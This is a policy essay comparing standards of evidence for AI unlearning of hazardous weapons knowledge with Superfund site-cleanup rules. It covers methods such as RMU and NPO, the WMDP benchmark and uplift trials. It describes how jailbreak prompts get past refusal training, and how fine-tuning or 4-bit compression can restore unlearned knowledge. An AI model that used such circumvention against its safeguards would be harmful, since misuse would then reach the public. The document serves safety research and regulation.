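# Standards of Evidence for Claims That Hazardous Knowledge Was Unlearned

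## What unlearning claims and how contaminated sites are declared clean

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained AI model so that it no longer has certain knowledge or abilities, without retraining it from scratch. Interest in it grew out of privacy law, after Europe's data protection regulation gave people a right to have their personal data erased and researchers wondered how to remove one person's records from a trained model. The aim has since widened, and *machine unlearning*, a glossary entry by the US standards agency NIST, covers both deleting a user's records and removing "unwanted capabilities or knowledge".

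That wider use requires someone to decide whether to accept a developer's claim. Suppose a developer has trained a language model that can explain how to make a virus more transmissible. The developer applies an unlearning procedure, reports that the model no longer contains this knowledge, and asks a regulator for fewer restrictions on who may use it and perhaps permission to publish it. The regulator cannot check the claim by looking inside the model, so it has to decide what evidence would justify agreeing, and how often that kind of evidence turns out to be wrong. Environmental agencies have faced a similar decision for more than forty years, each time a company reports that it has cleaned up contaminated land and wants the restrictions lifted.

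### Where a model keeps what it knows

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a program uses to turn text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). In training, the program takes a passage, computes a loss that is high when the model gave a low probability to the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower this loss. It repeats this over a very large body of text. The weights come to encode facts as a by-product of better prediction, without anyone entering them. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as distributed and entangled, meaning that many weights contribute to any one fact and the same weights contribute to many others.

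In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) warn policymakers against thinking of a model as a database. A model has no entry for a given virology paper that a developer could find and delete. The developer can remove the paper from the training data and train a new model. Researchers often call this the gold standard of unlearning, but it is usually too expensive for the largest models.

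Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller body of data, and it costs less than the original training. Developers use it to change a model's manner, skills or willingness to answer. In refusal training, they fine-tune the model to decline dangerous requests. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) call refusal training the primary safeguard against misuse, but note that a refusing model still has the answer. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt built to get round the refusal, can bring it out. Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself, so if it works, a user who gets past the refusal still can't get the answer.

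The methods used to unlearn hazardous knowledge are also forms of fine-tuning, however, so a different aim does not guarantee a different result. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, sort unlearning work by the kind of result promised. Exact unlearning produces a model equivalent to one trained without the unwanted data. Approximate unlearning limits the statistical influence of that data. Heuristic unlearning aims to remove knowledge in a looser sense, close to ordinary safety training, and includes most work on weapons-related knowledge. Because heuristic unlearning offers no proof that the knowledge is gone, a developer's claim rests entirely on tests.

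### Three ways to unlearn

All three methods below need a forget set, the text with the material the model is meant to lose, and a retain set, the text with the material it is meant to keep.

**Gradient difference** runs training backwards on the forget set and forwards on the retain set. Ordinary training lowers the loss, so raising it on the forget set should roughly undo what the model learned there. Shankar and colleagues write the combined objective as

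$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \lambda\, L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

where θ stands for the weights and λ sets how hard the procedure pushes towards forgetting. The retain term is there because the backwards step is destructive on its own. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, applied it alone and watched the model's general usefulness fall quickly to zero, while forgetting improved for a short time and then worsened too. The model ended up producing gibberish. They trace the collapse to the loss itself, which has no upper limit. Even after the model has stopped predicting a passage, each further step pushes just as hard as before. Adding the retain term helps, but the two forces can differ greatly in size, and then the larger one decides the direction of the update whatever it happens to be about.

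**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** is Zhang and colleagues' repair. They borrowed from a technique that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and kept only the rejected half, with the forget set in that role. The loss to be minimized is

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

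Here r is the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set answer divided by the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a setting. Differentiating shows that each example's gradient is now weighted by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start r is 1 and the weight is 1, exactly as in the backwards method. With β at 1, once the probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, the weight is about 0.02 and the example has little further effect. Zhang and colleagues prove that this makes the drift towards collapse exponentially slower. They tested NPO on TOFU, a set of biographies of 200 invented authors, and got reasonable results when the model had to forget half of the authors, while older methods struggled to forget a tenth.

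A model's probabilities must add up to one, so any probability NPO takes from one answer goes to others. Shankar and colleagues describe how it can shift to paraphrases of the answer the developer wanted to remove. A test that checks only for the original wording would then record a success.

**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)**, which Li and colleagues introduced, leaves the model's answers aside and works on its activations, the intermediate numbers that pass from one layer of the model to the next. The procedure goes as follows:

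1. Choose a layer fairly early in the model, and draw one random direction **u**, which stays fixed from then on.
2. Feed in hazardous text, and measure how far the activations at that layer lie from a large multiple of **u**.
3. Feed in harmless text, and measure how far the activations have moved from those of the original model, of which the developer keeps a frozen copy.
4. Combine the two measurements into one loss, and lower it with a single update that changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. Then repeat with fresh text of both kinds.

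In symbols, with h for the activations at the chosen layer,

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h_{\text{new}} - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{old}} \rVert^2$$

where c scales the disturbance and α the protection. The later layers, which RMU does not touch, receive an oversized signal in a meaningless direction whenever hazardous material comes up, and cannot do much with it. It is a fair question whether this removes anything or scrambles the line on which it travels. Li and colleagues raise it themselves: because only three layers change, they write, RMU perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than it unlearns it.

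### The WMDP questions

To measure the effect, Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, at a cost of more than $200,000. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so blind guessing scores 25 per cent. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) gives the split as 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The test is a proxy because a public test of real weapons knowledge would help attackers. The question writers instead asked about precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous material, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

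Li and colleagues used RMU to try to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from three models. They left chemistry out because they were unsure whether the benefit would be worth the damage to general ability. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, to show any such damage. All figures are percentages of correct answers before and after RMU.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
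|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Scores on hazardous questions fell most of the way to chance, while general scores hardly moved. However, accuracy dropped sharply on the two MMLU subjects closest to the target, virology and computer security, and the overall MMLU figure hides this. Li and colleagues also used 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Scores on these questions were similar to scores on the public ones both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions are a good proxy for more dangerous ones, but it doesn't establish whether a low score means the knowledge is missing.

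RMU, NPO and WMDP all date from 2024. New methods are now usually compared with RMU and NPO, and the WMDP question set is still the usual test. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) refines RMU by choosing which internal features to disturb. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) reports lower WMDP scores than RMU and slightly higher MMLU scores. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, from the same month, treats WMDP as the standard test for hazardous knowledge, and Inspect Evals' *WMDP* page lists it in the UK government's open collection of model tests. TRAILS's *UMD Team Develops Precise “Undo Button” for AI Memory* describes a different approach, which uses snapshots saved during training to work out how particular data changed a model and then reverses the change. Regulators should consider which models all this research uses, since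 *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* ran its experiments on Zephyr-7B and the even smaller Phi-1.5B, both from 2023 and far weaker than any model whose release would now worry a government.

### Not shown, hard to reach, gone

"The model no longer has this knowledge" can mean at least three things, and developers seldom specify which.

The weakest meaning of "unlearned" is that the model does not show the knowledge when asked in the ordinary way. A WMDP score near 25 per cent supports little more than this. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects activations while the model runs, without changing its weights. On Zephyr-7B, it lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.10 to 26.47 per cent, below RMU's score on the same model, while MMLU fell only from 58.90 to 58.05. The WMDP score was close to chance even though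 everything the model had learned was still in its weights. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score likely lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. That inference is reasonable for an unaltered model, but it no longer follows once a developer has modified the model to lower the score.

A stronger claim is that the knowledge is hard to extract, so that anyone trying would need skill, time or money. The evidence for this is a record of serious attempts, and Li and colleagues made two. First, they trained simple classifiers on the activations of RMU models, using half of the WMDP questions, and tested whether the classifiers could pick out the right answers to the other half. They did only slightly better than chance. Second, they ran an automated search for jailbreak prompts against Yi-34B. The search jailbroke the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but it had produced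 only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one processor. However, they tried the search on only one biology question and one cybersecurity question, and a stronger attack can always overturn a claim of difficulty. Other researchers later found attacks on RMU models that recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy.

The strongest meaning of "unlearned" is that the knowledge is gone from the weights. Shankar and colleagues, who use a similar three-level scheme, define the top level as equivalence to a model trained from scratch without the forget set, in its internal representations as well as its answers. None of the methods they reviewed meets this standard. Some approximate versions of it come with proofs, but Bogen and colleagues note that researchers developed nearly all of these for simpler models, such as image classifiers, and that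 they do not carry over directly to models that generate text.

Even this definition leaves a gap, which Bogen and colleagues identify. Removal works on discrete items in the training data, whereas "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" is something a capable model may piece together from ordinary chemistry. A model that never saw a hazardous paper could therefore still give a hazardous answer. A developer could then truthfully report that the documents have left no trace, even though the model still has the ability that concerns the regulator in the opening example.

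### Open weights and hosted access

How much these distinctions matter depends on what outsiders can do with the model. A company that hosts a model keeps the weights on its own computers and lets customers send text and get text back. It can watch for suspicious use, filter answers and withdraw the model if a problem appears. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model, and no one can recall it.

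Li and colleagues designed RMU for hosted models. They exclude fine-tuning after unlearning from the threats they address, reasoning that a hosting company can always apply unlearning just before it serves the model, even when customers have paid to fine-tune their own version. They also suggest that the company keep the original model and offer it to vetted virologists and security professionals. Under this arrangement, the unlearning claim covers only the copy that the public can query, and for that copy it may be enough that the knowledge is hard to reach.

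With open weights, the attacker acts last. Anyone can fine-tune the model, inspect its activations or remove the parts that suppress the knowledge. Li and colleagues state that their work does not address relearning in open models. Users could also undo unlearning without knowing it had been done. People who run downloaded models on cheap hardware routinely compress them by storing each weight in 4 bits, which allows only sixteen distinct values. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that existing unlearning methods fail under this compression, presumably because rounding erases the small changes that unlearning made to the weights.

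Shankar and colleagues conclude that true forgetting is the only meaningful defence for hazardous knowledge. That seems right for open weights but too strict for a hosted model. They grade attackers by how much access they have, which suggests that the defence required should also depend on access.

### How the United States declares a site clean

Superfund, the programme used here for comparison, began with a scandal at Love Canal, a neighbourhood of Niagara Falls, New York. Residents noticed bad smells, oozing liquids and dying plants. In 1978 the cause was revealed to be thousands of tons of chemicals that the Hooker Chemical Company had buried there in 55-gallon drums when it owned the land. Scholars Strategy Network's *Why America Still Needs the Superfund Program* credits the residents' protests with spurring Congress to act. Congressional committees held hearings in 1979 on what it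 would take to clean up thousands of such places, and on 11 December 1980 Congress enacted the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act. The law taxed the chemical and petroleum industries to pay for cleaning up abandoned sites. According to Milestone Documents' *Superfund*, the tax raised about $1.6 billion over five years. The programme took its name from the fund that held this money.

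Congress had passed the statute quickly, in the last weeks of an outgoing president's term. An encyclopedia article, *Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (1980)*, reports that critics trace many of the programme's later problems to this haste, since the statute lacked critical details. The amendments of October 1986 supplied many of these. *The Superfund Amendments and Reauthorization Act (SARA)*, from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the programme, explains that they drew on the agency's six years of experience. They stressed permanent remedies and new treatment technologies, and required clean-ups to take account of standards in other federal and state laws.

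The emphasis on permanence bears directly on unlearning. An engineer can destroy buried waste or seal it under a cap. A capped site may look clean to everyone who walks across it, but the waste is still dangerous to anyone who digs. In the terms used above, a cap makes the hazard hard to reach, and in 1986 Congress stated a preference for eliminating the hazard instead.

The sequence that a site goes through, which CLU-IN's *The Superfund Remedial Process* sets out on a single page, runs roughly like this:

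- **Investigation.** EPA reviews the site's history, visits it, and places the worst cases on the National Priorities List. A longer study then establishes what is in the ground, how far it extends and whom it threatens.
- **Choice of remedy.** The same study compares the likely performance and cost of the treatment options. EPA publishes its preferred plan, takes comments from the public, and fixes its choice in a document called the record of decision, as EPA's *Superfund Cleanup Process* describes.
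- **Clean-up.** Engineers design the remedy in detail and build it.
- **Verification and certification.** Measurements have to show that the site meets the clean-up standards. EPA records the outcome in close-out reports and can eventually delete the site from the list.
- **Review.** Five-year reviews check whether a remedy still protects people, and under some conditions EPA can demand more work.

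EPA deletes sites slowly. It dates the first deletion, of the Friedman Property in New Jersey, to 1986. Feltman-Frank (2022) reports in *Achieving “Some” Upfront Certainty and Resolve in Superfund Settlements* that by 2022 EPA had deleted 448 sites and 1,333 remained active, though remedy construction was complete at most of the active sites.

Unlearning research has counterparts to some of these steps but tends to combine them. For RMU, a single team chose the hazard, wrote the questions, invented the remedy and measured the result. It also built the biology forget set from papers used to generate the biology questions. This is normal and useful in research, but an environmental regulator would still be missing most of the documentation needed to release a hazard to the public.

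Comparing unlearning to site cleanup is an argument by analogy, with the usual limits. In both cases, the party that created a hazard says it is gone and gains if others believe it, nobody can inspect the whole model or site, and outsiders are harmed if the claim is wrong. These similarities are a reason to ask about models the questions that regulators learned to ask about land, but not to expect the same answers. A laboratory can measure how many milligrams of lead a kilogram of soil contains, but no comparable unit exists for knowledge of virology. Unlike lead in soil, unlearned knowledge also has people all over the world working to bring it back.

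The comparison seems to be new in this form. The closest earlier proposal is Frazier's *Building an AI Superfund* (2024), which starts from a Vermont law that makes large emitters of greenhouse gases pay towards the state's climate costs. Frazier suggests that AI developers, and companies that adopt AI quickly, should likewise pay for public harms such as cyberattacks and unemployment. Feltman-Frank notes that Superfund has had two goals from the beginning, to remedy the threat and to hold those responsible to account. Frazier's proposal addresses the second goal but not how to prove that the threat has been remedied.

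## How much hazardous material or knowledge may remain

Superfund allows some contamination to remain on land because some waste is too deep or too widely scattered to remove at a reasonable cost. EPA therefore sets a release criterion, the limit a site must meet before the agency lifts restrictions on it. The danger that remains below that limit is the residual risk. For substances that cause cancer, EPA expresses this as excess lifetime cancer risk, the added chance that a person will develop cancer during their lifetime because of exposure to the site.

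### The acceptable range

The National Contingency Plan of 1990, the regulation that governs Superfund clean-ups, puts acceptable excess risk between 10⁻⁴ (one in 10,000) and 10⁻⁶ (one in a million). Planners start from 10⁻⁶, the "point of departure", and may move towards 10⁻⁴ if conditions at the site justify it. According to a memo to EPA's regional offices, *Role of the Baseline Risk Assessment in Superfund Remedy Selection Decisions* (Clay, 1991), a site with a total risk below 10⁻⁴ generally needs no clean-up, but once EPA has decided to clean a site, it prefers to reach 10⁻⁶. EPA may therefore leave a site with a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁵ as it is, while aiming for a level fifty times lower at a more contaminated site.

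Clay adds that the upper end is "not a discrete line". Officials may accept an estimate slightly above 10⁻⁴, or order work at a site with an estimate below it if they doubt that estimate. A limit from another law, such as a drinking-water standard, can also replace the calculation. EPA generally treats a site that meets such a limit as safe even if the computed risk falls outside the range.

According to the memo, assessors calculate risk for the highest exposure they can reasonably expect under present and likely future uses of the land, adding together the routes by which one person could be exposed. They may not assume that fences or legal restrictions will keep people away. A regulator could apply the same rule to a hosted model by testing it with its refusals and output filters switched off, before deciding how much credit to give those safeguards.

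### From a concentration to a risk

A laboratory can measure how much of a substance the soil contains, but someone still has to work out how that amount affects people. ITRC's *Determining Cleanup Goals at Radioactively Contaminated Sites* (2002), a survey by a coalition of state regulators, gives enough detail to follow how this was done for an industrial worker at risk from uranium-234 in Melton Valley, part of the Oak Ridge nuclear reservation in Tennessee.

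1. **Concentration.** Suppose each gram of soil contains 6,540 picocuries of uranium-234. A picocurie is a unit of radioactivity equal to about two atomic decays a minute.
2. **Exposure.** The assessors assumed that the worker accidentally swallows 12.5 grams of soil a year for 25 years, or 312.5 grams in all. They also counted a tiny amount of inhaled dust and the radiation that reaches the body from outside.
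3. **Dose.** Multiplying the two gives about 2.04 million picocuries swallowed over a working life.
4. **Risk.** A slope factor converts the dose into a probability of cancer. With the other two routes included, the result is 10⁻⁴.

In practice, regulators work backwards from a fixed risk, dividing it by the slope factor and the amount of soil taken in to get a permitted concentration. At Melton Valley they also calculated the concentration that would give the worker a radiation dose of 25 millirems a year. The result, 6,020 picocuries per gram, was slightly stricter than the risk-based figure, so they rounded it to 6,000 and made that the limit.

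Very little of this comes from measurements at the site. For radioactive substances, the slope factor is the average risk per unit of intake in a population with the death rates of the United States in 1970, as EPA explained in the Federal Register (2007). For chemicals, EPA's *Regional Screening Levels (RSLs)* describes the slope factor as a plausible upper-bound estimate, which errs towards caution. The 12.5 grams is an assumption about how a certain kind of person behaves, and the result changes for a different kind of person. The Federal Register notice gives figures for two kinds of people exposed to plutonium in soil at Rocky Flats, a former weapons plant in Colorado. A concentration of 9.8 picocuries per gram corresponds to a risk of 10⁻⁶ for someone working at a wildlife refuge there, while an average of 20 corresponds to about 10⁻⁵ for someone living there. Risk rises in proportion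 to concentration, so soil at 20 picocuries per gram would be about five times as dangerous for the resident as for the refuge worker.

### How Rocky Flats got its limit

Rocky Flats, 16 miles from Denver, made plutonium cores for nuclear weapons from 1952 to 1989. The largest leak came from more than 5,000 drums of oils and solvents containing plutonium, stored outdoors at what was later called the 903 Pad. The drums corroded, and wind carried the contaminated soil over many acres.

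In 1995 a working group set up to convey local people's wishes to the Department of Energy (DOE) recommended by consensus a clean-up to the background level of radiation. Its members were willing to wait generations for the technology. Moore (2005), who took part in later negotiations for a local peace group and strongly opposed the outcome, gives this account in *The bait-and-switch cleanup*. In 1996 DOE, EPA and the state of Colorado adopted an interim limit of 651 picocuries of plutonium per gram of soil.

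The ITRC survey shows how the agencies arrived at this number. For an annual dose of 15 millirems, they calculated that soil could contain 252 picocuries of plutonium per gram if a family lived on it, 1,088 if people worked there in an office, and 9,906 if people only visited it as open space. The highest figure is 39 times the lowest, for the same material and the same dose. The agencies expected no one to live at Rocky Flats, but in case restrictions on the land failed, they allowed a resident 85 millirems a year, which corresponds to 1,429 picocuries per gram. Plutonium at Rocky Flats is mixed with americium, another radioactive metal, and counting both lowers the permitted plutonium to about 650.

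Nearby residents objected that other sites had much lower limits. Moore lists 34 picocuries at Hanford in Washington state, 40 at Enewetak Atoll in the Pacific and 200 at the Nevada Test Site. IEER's *Setting Cleanup Standards to Protect Future Generations*, from a research group that favoured a stricter limit, says the outcry forced DOE to pay for an independent review. Risk Assessment Corporation (RAC) carried out the review over 18 months with a panel of technical specialists and lay people. According to RAC's *Rocky Flats Soil Action Level Project*, the reviewers built seven exposure scenarios and did not consider the cost of clean-up. They also allowed for prairie fires, which strip away vegetation and let more dust into the air.

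In February 2000 they recommended 35 picocuries, on the assumption that a ranching family would live on the land. That is the figure in GAO's *Cleanup and Closure of Rocky Flats* (2001), a report by Congress's audit agency, and both Moore and IEER agree with it. The company's own project page gives 10. The reason for the difference is unclear, though the auditors mention that protecting nearby streams might require 10 or lower. They also published the contractor's estimates of what each limit would mean at the 903 Pad:

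| Plutonium limit (picocuries per gram) | Acres to clean | Truckloads of waste | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 651 | 5.4 | 1,130 | $35.0 million |
| 115 | 18.8 | 1,860 | $47.8 million |
| 35 | 48.8 | 3,430 | $74.9 million |
| 10 | 341.7 | 18,680 | $339.6 million |

The cost roughly doubles when the cleanup limit drops from 651 to 35. It more than quadruples when the limit drops from 35 to 10, because a thin layer of plutonium covers a very large area.

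The agencies settled on 50 picocuries in June 2003, but only for the top three feet of soil. Moore reports that they allowed 1,000 between three and six feet down, with small pockets of up to 6,000, and set no limit below six feet. He explains that Congress and DOE had already fixed the total budget at about $7 billion, of which $473 million was for soil and water, so the agencies left more contamination underground in exchange for a cleaner surface. CBS4's *State*, a later television report on contaminated soil near the refuge, also gives 50 as the clean-up standard. The often-quoted cut from 651 to 50 is therefore misleading for the site as a whole, since it applies only to the top three feet.

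By then the agencies were also calculating risk for a different land user, a refuge worker, because Congress had made Rocky Flats a wildlife refuge in December 2001. In preliminary 2002 figures from the ITRC survey, a refuge worker reaches a risk of 10⁻⁴ at 738 picocuries with americium counted, so even the old limit of 651 would have fallen just inside EPA's range. For a child living on the site, the same method gives about 190, so the old limit would have been more than three times the top of that range. The surface limit of 50 falls within the range for both. The agencies and their critics therefore ended up fairly close on surface contamination, and most of their remaining disagreement was about contamination underground.

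Protection from the buried plutonium depends on people obeying legal limits on how the site is used, called institutional controls. EPA's *Corrective Action Decision/Record of Decision for Rocky Flats Plant (USDOE)* (2006) bans occupied buildings, new wells and digging below three feet in the central area, apart from work on the remedy and on existing utility lines. The digging ban starts at the depth where the strict limit on plutonium in soil ends. Plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity.

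Toxicology determined only part of the Rocky Flats limit. Congress chose the land use and, with DOE, the budget, and the three agencies chose the person to protect. The public's objections led to an outside review that used different assumptions, and this probably did more to lower the surface limit than any new finding about plutonium. A developer who defines the "typical user" in a safety assessment can similarly influence its result. A model that is safe with a curious teenager at a chat window may be unsafe with a trained biologist who can fine-tune it. An open-weight model also has no equivalent of the Rocky Flats ban on digging.

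### What to measure in a model

A soil limit has a natural unit because plutonium comes in amounts. For knowledge, there are at least four candidates, and a limit would read quite differently in each:

| Unit | What a limit might require |
|---|---|
| Test accuracy above chance | The model scores no more than three points above guessing on hazardous questions |
| Recovery rate | After fine-tuning on a set amount of data, the model regains no more than a set share of its former accuracy |
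| Cost of relearning | No known method restores the knowledge for less than a set amount of data and computing |
| Help to people | Beginners who use the model complete a hazardous task no more often than beginners who use a search engine |

**Accuracy above chance** is the easiest to measure, and laboratories can reproduce it exactly. On a test with four options, a model that knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on average. On this simple assumption, when RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP biology score from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent, the share of answers the model knew fell from about 52 to about 8 per cent.

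Eight per cent of 1,273 questions is still about 100 questions. Because the score counts every question equally, it doesn't show whether the remaining correct answers cover textbook trivia or the one step at which amateurs usually fail. It also doesn't distinguish suppressed knowledge from missing knowledge.

EPA publishes screening levels for hundreds of chemicals. Soil that exceeds one may need a closer look, but the agency warns against using the levels as clean-up standards. A WMDP score could serve as a similarly rough screen. A high score after unlearning is enough to reject the claim that hazardous knowledge was unlearned, while a low score should only lead to further testing.

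**Recovery rate** is a measure of remaining knowledge that the score may have missed. A tester fine-tunes the unlearned model and the original on the same limited data, then divides the unlearned model's accuracy by the original's. If the original reaches 64 per cent and the unlearned model 58, the recovery rate is 0.91, which suggests that most of the knowledge was still there.

A model that guessed every answer would score 25 per cent and have a recovery rate of 0.39, so a model could meet a limit of, say, 0.3 only by scoring below chance. Subtracting 25 points from both scores fixes this. Fine-tuning also teaches new material while it restores old knowledge. A model that never saw the hazardous material would improve too, and without such a model for comparison the tester cannot tell how much of the recovery is new learning. The rate is also relative to the original model's ability, so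 full recovery may be harmless if that model was weak, and recovery of a third may be dangerous if it was very strong.

**Relearning effort** is what an attacker needs to recover the knowledge, measured in tokens of training text, hours of computing or dollars. These units mean the same thing for every model, and a regulator can compare them with the resources of a criminal group. Later experiments on models whose developers filtered their training data have produced figures of this kind. But any measured figure reflects the best attack tried so far, and the effort actually needed may be much lower. It also falls as hardware gets cheaper and fine-tuning methods improve.

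Open-weight models pose a problem that contaminated soil does not, because the first person to restore the knowledge can publish the restored model for everyone else to download. A relearning cost of $50,000 might deter nearly every individual attacker, but the protection would still fail completely if one curious hobbyist with a grant paid it and published the result. A limit for an open-weight model therefore has to be based on the most capable person likely to try, even if that person intends no harm.

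**Measured help to people**, usually called uplift, is the unit closest to what a regulator wants to prevent. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without a model and compare how many complete a task. The result captures what the other units leave out, such as whether a beginner asks useful questions, notices a wrong answer, or can carry out the instructions by hand. Testing all of this is slow and expensive, and researchers have to use harmless substitutes for the real task.

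### Do higher test scores mean more help?

Recent evidence suggests that test scores are a poor guide to uplift, at least for laboratory work. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025) consists of questions about practical problems in virology experiments. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent. If scores translated directly into help, a beginner using such a model should have a large advantage in the laboratory.

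*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted the tasks, some with access to language models and the others with only the internet. In the model group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6 per cent in the internet group, or about four people against five. The model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement in success, but the uncertainty ranged from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit.

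Work at a computer gave a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on some tests. The results may differ because laboratory work depends on manual skill that text cannot supply, or because the laboratory trial was too small. Researchers would need about 350 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling from 6 to 12 per cent. The laboratory trial also used models from mid-2025, which are far weaker than today's, so it offers little reassurance about a model released now.

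These studies compared people using ordinary models with people using only the internet. To judge an unlearning claim, a regulator would want a third group using the unlearned model. If that group did no better than the internet group, while users of the original model did much better, the developer would have strong evidence that the removal worked for people who use the model without modifying it. The trial would not show what someone could do after fine-tuning the model.

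### A limit without a dose-response curve

A serious objection to all of this is that no one has a dose-response curve for knowledge. Superfund can connect a concentration to a risk because it has such a curve, which relates the amount a person takes in to the chance of harm. Without one, no one can calculate how many fewer attacks will follow if a model answers 8 per cent of hazardous questions instead of 52.

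The curve for radiation is less certain than the objection implies. Moore points out that exposure standards rest mainly on cancers among survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan, who received a single burst from outside the body, whereas inhaled plutonium irradiates tissue for years. Some experts have argued that low doses are more harmful than the standard straight-line assumption implies, and others that they are harmless. Still, they are arguing over how to extend a curve drawn from real cases, whereas biological attacks are so rare that there are almost no cases from which to draw one for models.

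More data might not help much, because the straight line is probably wrong for knowledge. If an attack has ten independent steps that must all succeed, raising the chance of success at each step from 50 to 60 per cent raises the chance of completing the attack from about 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. Raising it from 80 to 90 per cent at each step raises the overall chance from about 11 to 35 per cent, so one slope factor can't describe both attackers. Superfund's range also applies to the risk to one person at one site, whereas the harm from a model falls on people who have never used it, and the danger grows with the number of users.

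The objection succeeds against a limit expressed as a probability of harm, but it has less force against one expressed as the resources an attacker must use. Safes are already rated this way, by the number of minutes they resist an expert with specified tools, and the rating requires no estimate of how likely a burglary is. EPA's willingness to accept a drinking-water standard in place of a site's computed risk is a partial precedent, although health research supports that standard.

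A cost limit can have a principled stopping point. An attacker will either restore the knowledge to the unlearned model or get equivalent help in the cheapest other way, perhaps by training a clean model on published papers, depending on which costs less. Once restoring the knowledge costs more than the alternative, more thorough removal adds no protection. The Rocky Flats working group asked for a similar standard in 1995, a clean-up to background level.

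Unlike the level of natural radiation, the background level for AI changes whenever someone publishes a model. If a rival has already released an open-weight model with the same knowledge, *A* drops to almost nothing and the rule no longer requires the next developer to remove anything. Each company could then cite the others' models as a reason to leave the knowledge in its own. A regulator could avoid this by calculating *A* without counting other developers' models, but would then have to require some removals that do little good on their own.

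Someone also has to decide which attackers the limit should stop. A national weapons laboratory hardly needs a language model's help, and a person who can't run a fine-tuning script is unlikely to undo even a weak removal. The hard cases lie between them, such as a graduate student with some money and a rented processor, or a small group with one competent biologist. Choosing among these attackers is much like choosing between the rancher and the refuge worker, and a developer who has already scheduled the release should not make the choice.

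## Who must prove what, and how many samples it takes

Once a regulator has chosen a limit, someone has to show that a site or a model meets it. Testers can't measure every gram of soil or ask a model every possible question, so they take samples, which can be misleading. By chance, a contaminated site can give ten low readings, or a clean one several high ones. The regulator therefore has to decide in advance which mistake is worse, how often to tolerate each, and whom to rule against when the evidence is inconclusive.

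EPA's *Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual (MARSSIM)* (2026) is the standard guidance on these decisions for radioactive sites in the United States. EPA wrote it with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the departments of Energy and Defense, and the agencies published its second revision in July 2026. It deals mainly with the final status survey, the measurements a site owner makes after a clean-up to show that the site meets the release criterion. The agencies don't expect anyone to apply all of its recommendations literally at every site.

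### Presumed contaminated

The survey team divides the site into survey units and runs a separate hypothesis test on each one. The team starts with a presumption, called the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the data would be very unlikely if it were true. The team presumes that the unit exceeds the limit in Scenario A and that it meets the limit in Scenario B.

The team can make two mistakes in either scenario. It can release a unit that exceeds the limit, which is a false release, or it can hold back a unit that meets the limit, which costs the owner another survey or a needless clean-up. Statisticians name the errors by what happens to the presumption. Wrongly giving it up is a Type I error, with probability α, and wrongly keeping it is a Type II error, with probability β. This means that the symbol for a false release changes with the scenario:

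| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption | The unit exceeds the limit | The unit meets the limit |
| Type I error (α) | False release | Holding back a clean unit |
| Type II error (β) | Holding back a clean unit | False release |
| Effect of too few samples | More clean units fail | More contaminated units pass |

For most sites, EPA recommends Scenario A, which presumes the land is contaminated, or "guilty until proven innocent". EPA reasons that a hypothesis test makes the presumption hard to overturn, so the presumption should be the condition that would be most harmful to miss. Criminal courts presume innocence because they would rather free a guilty person than convict an innocent one.

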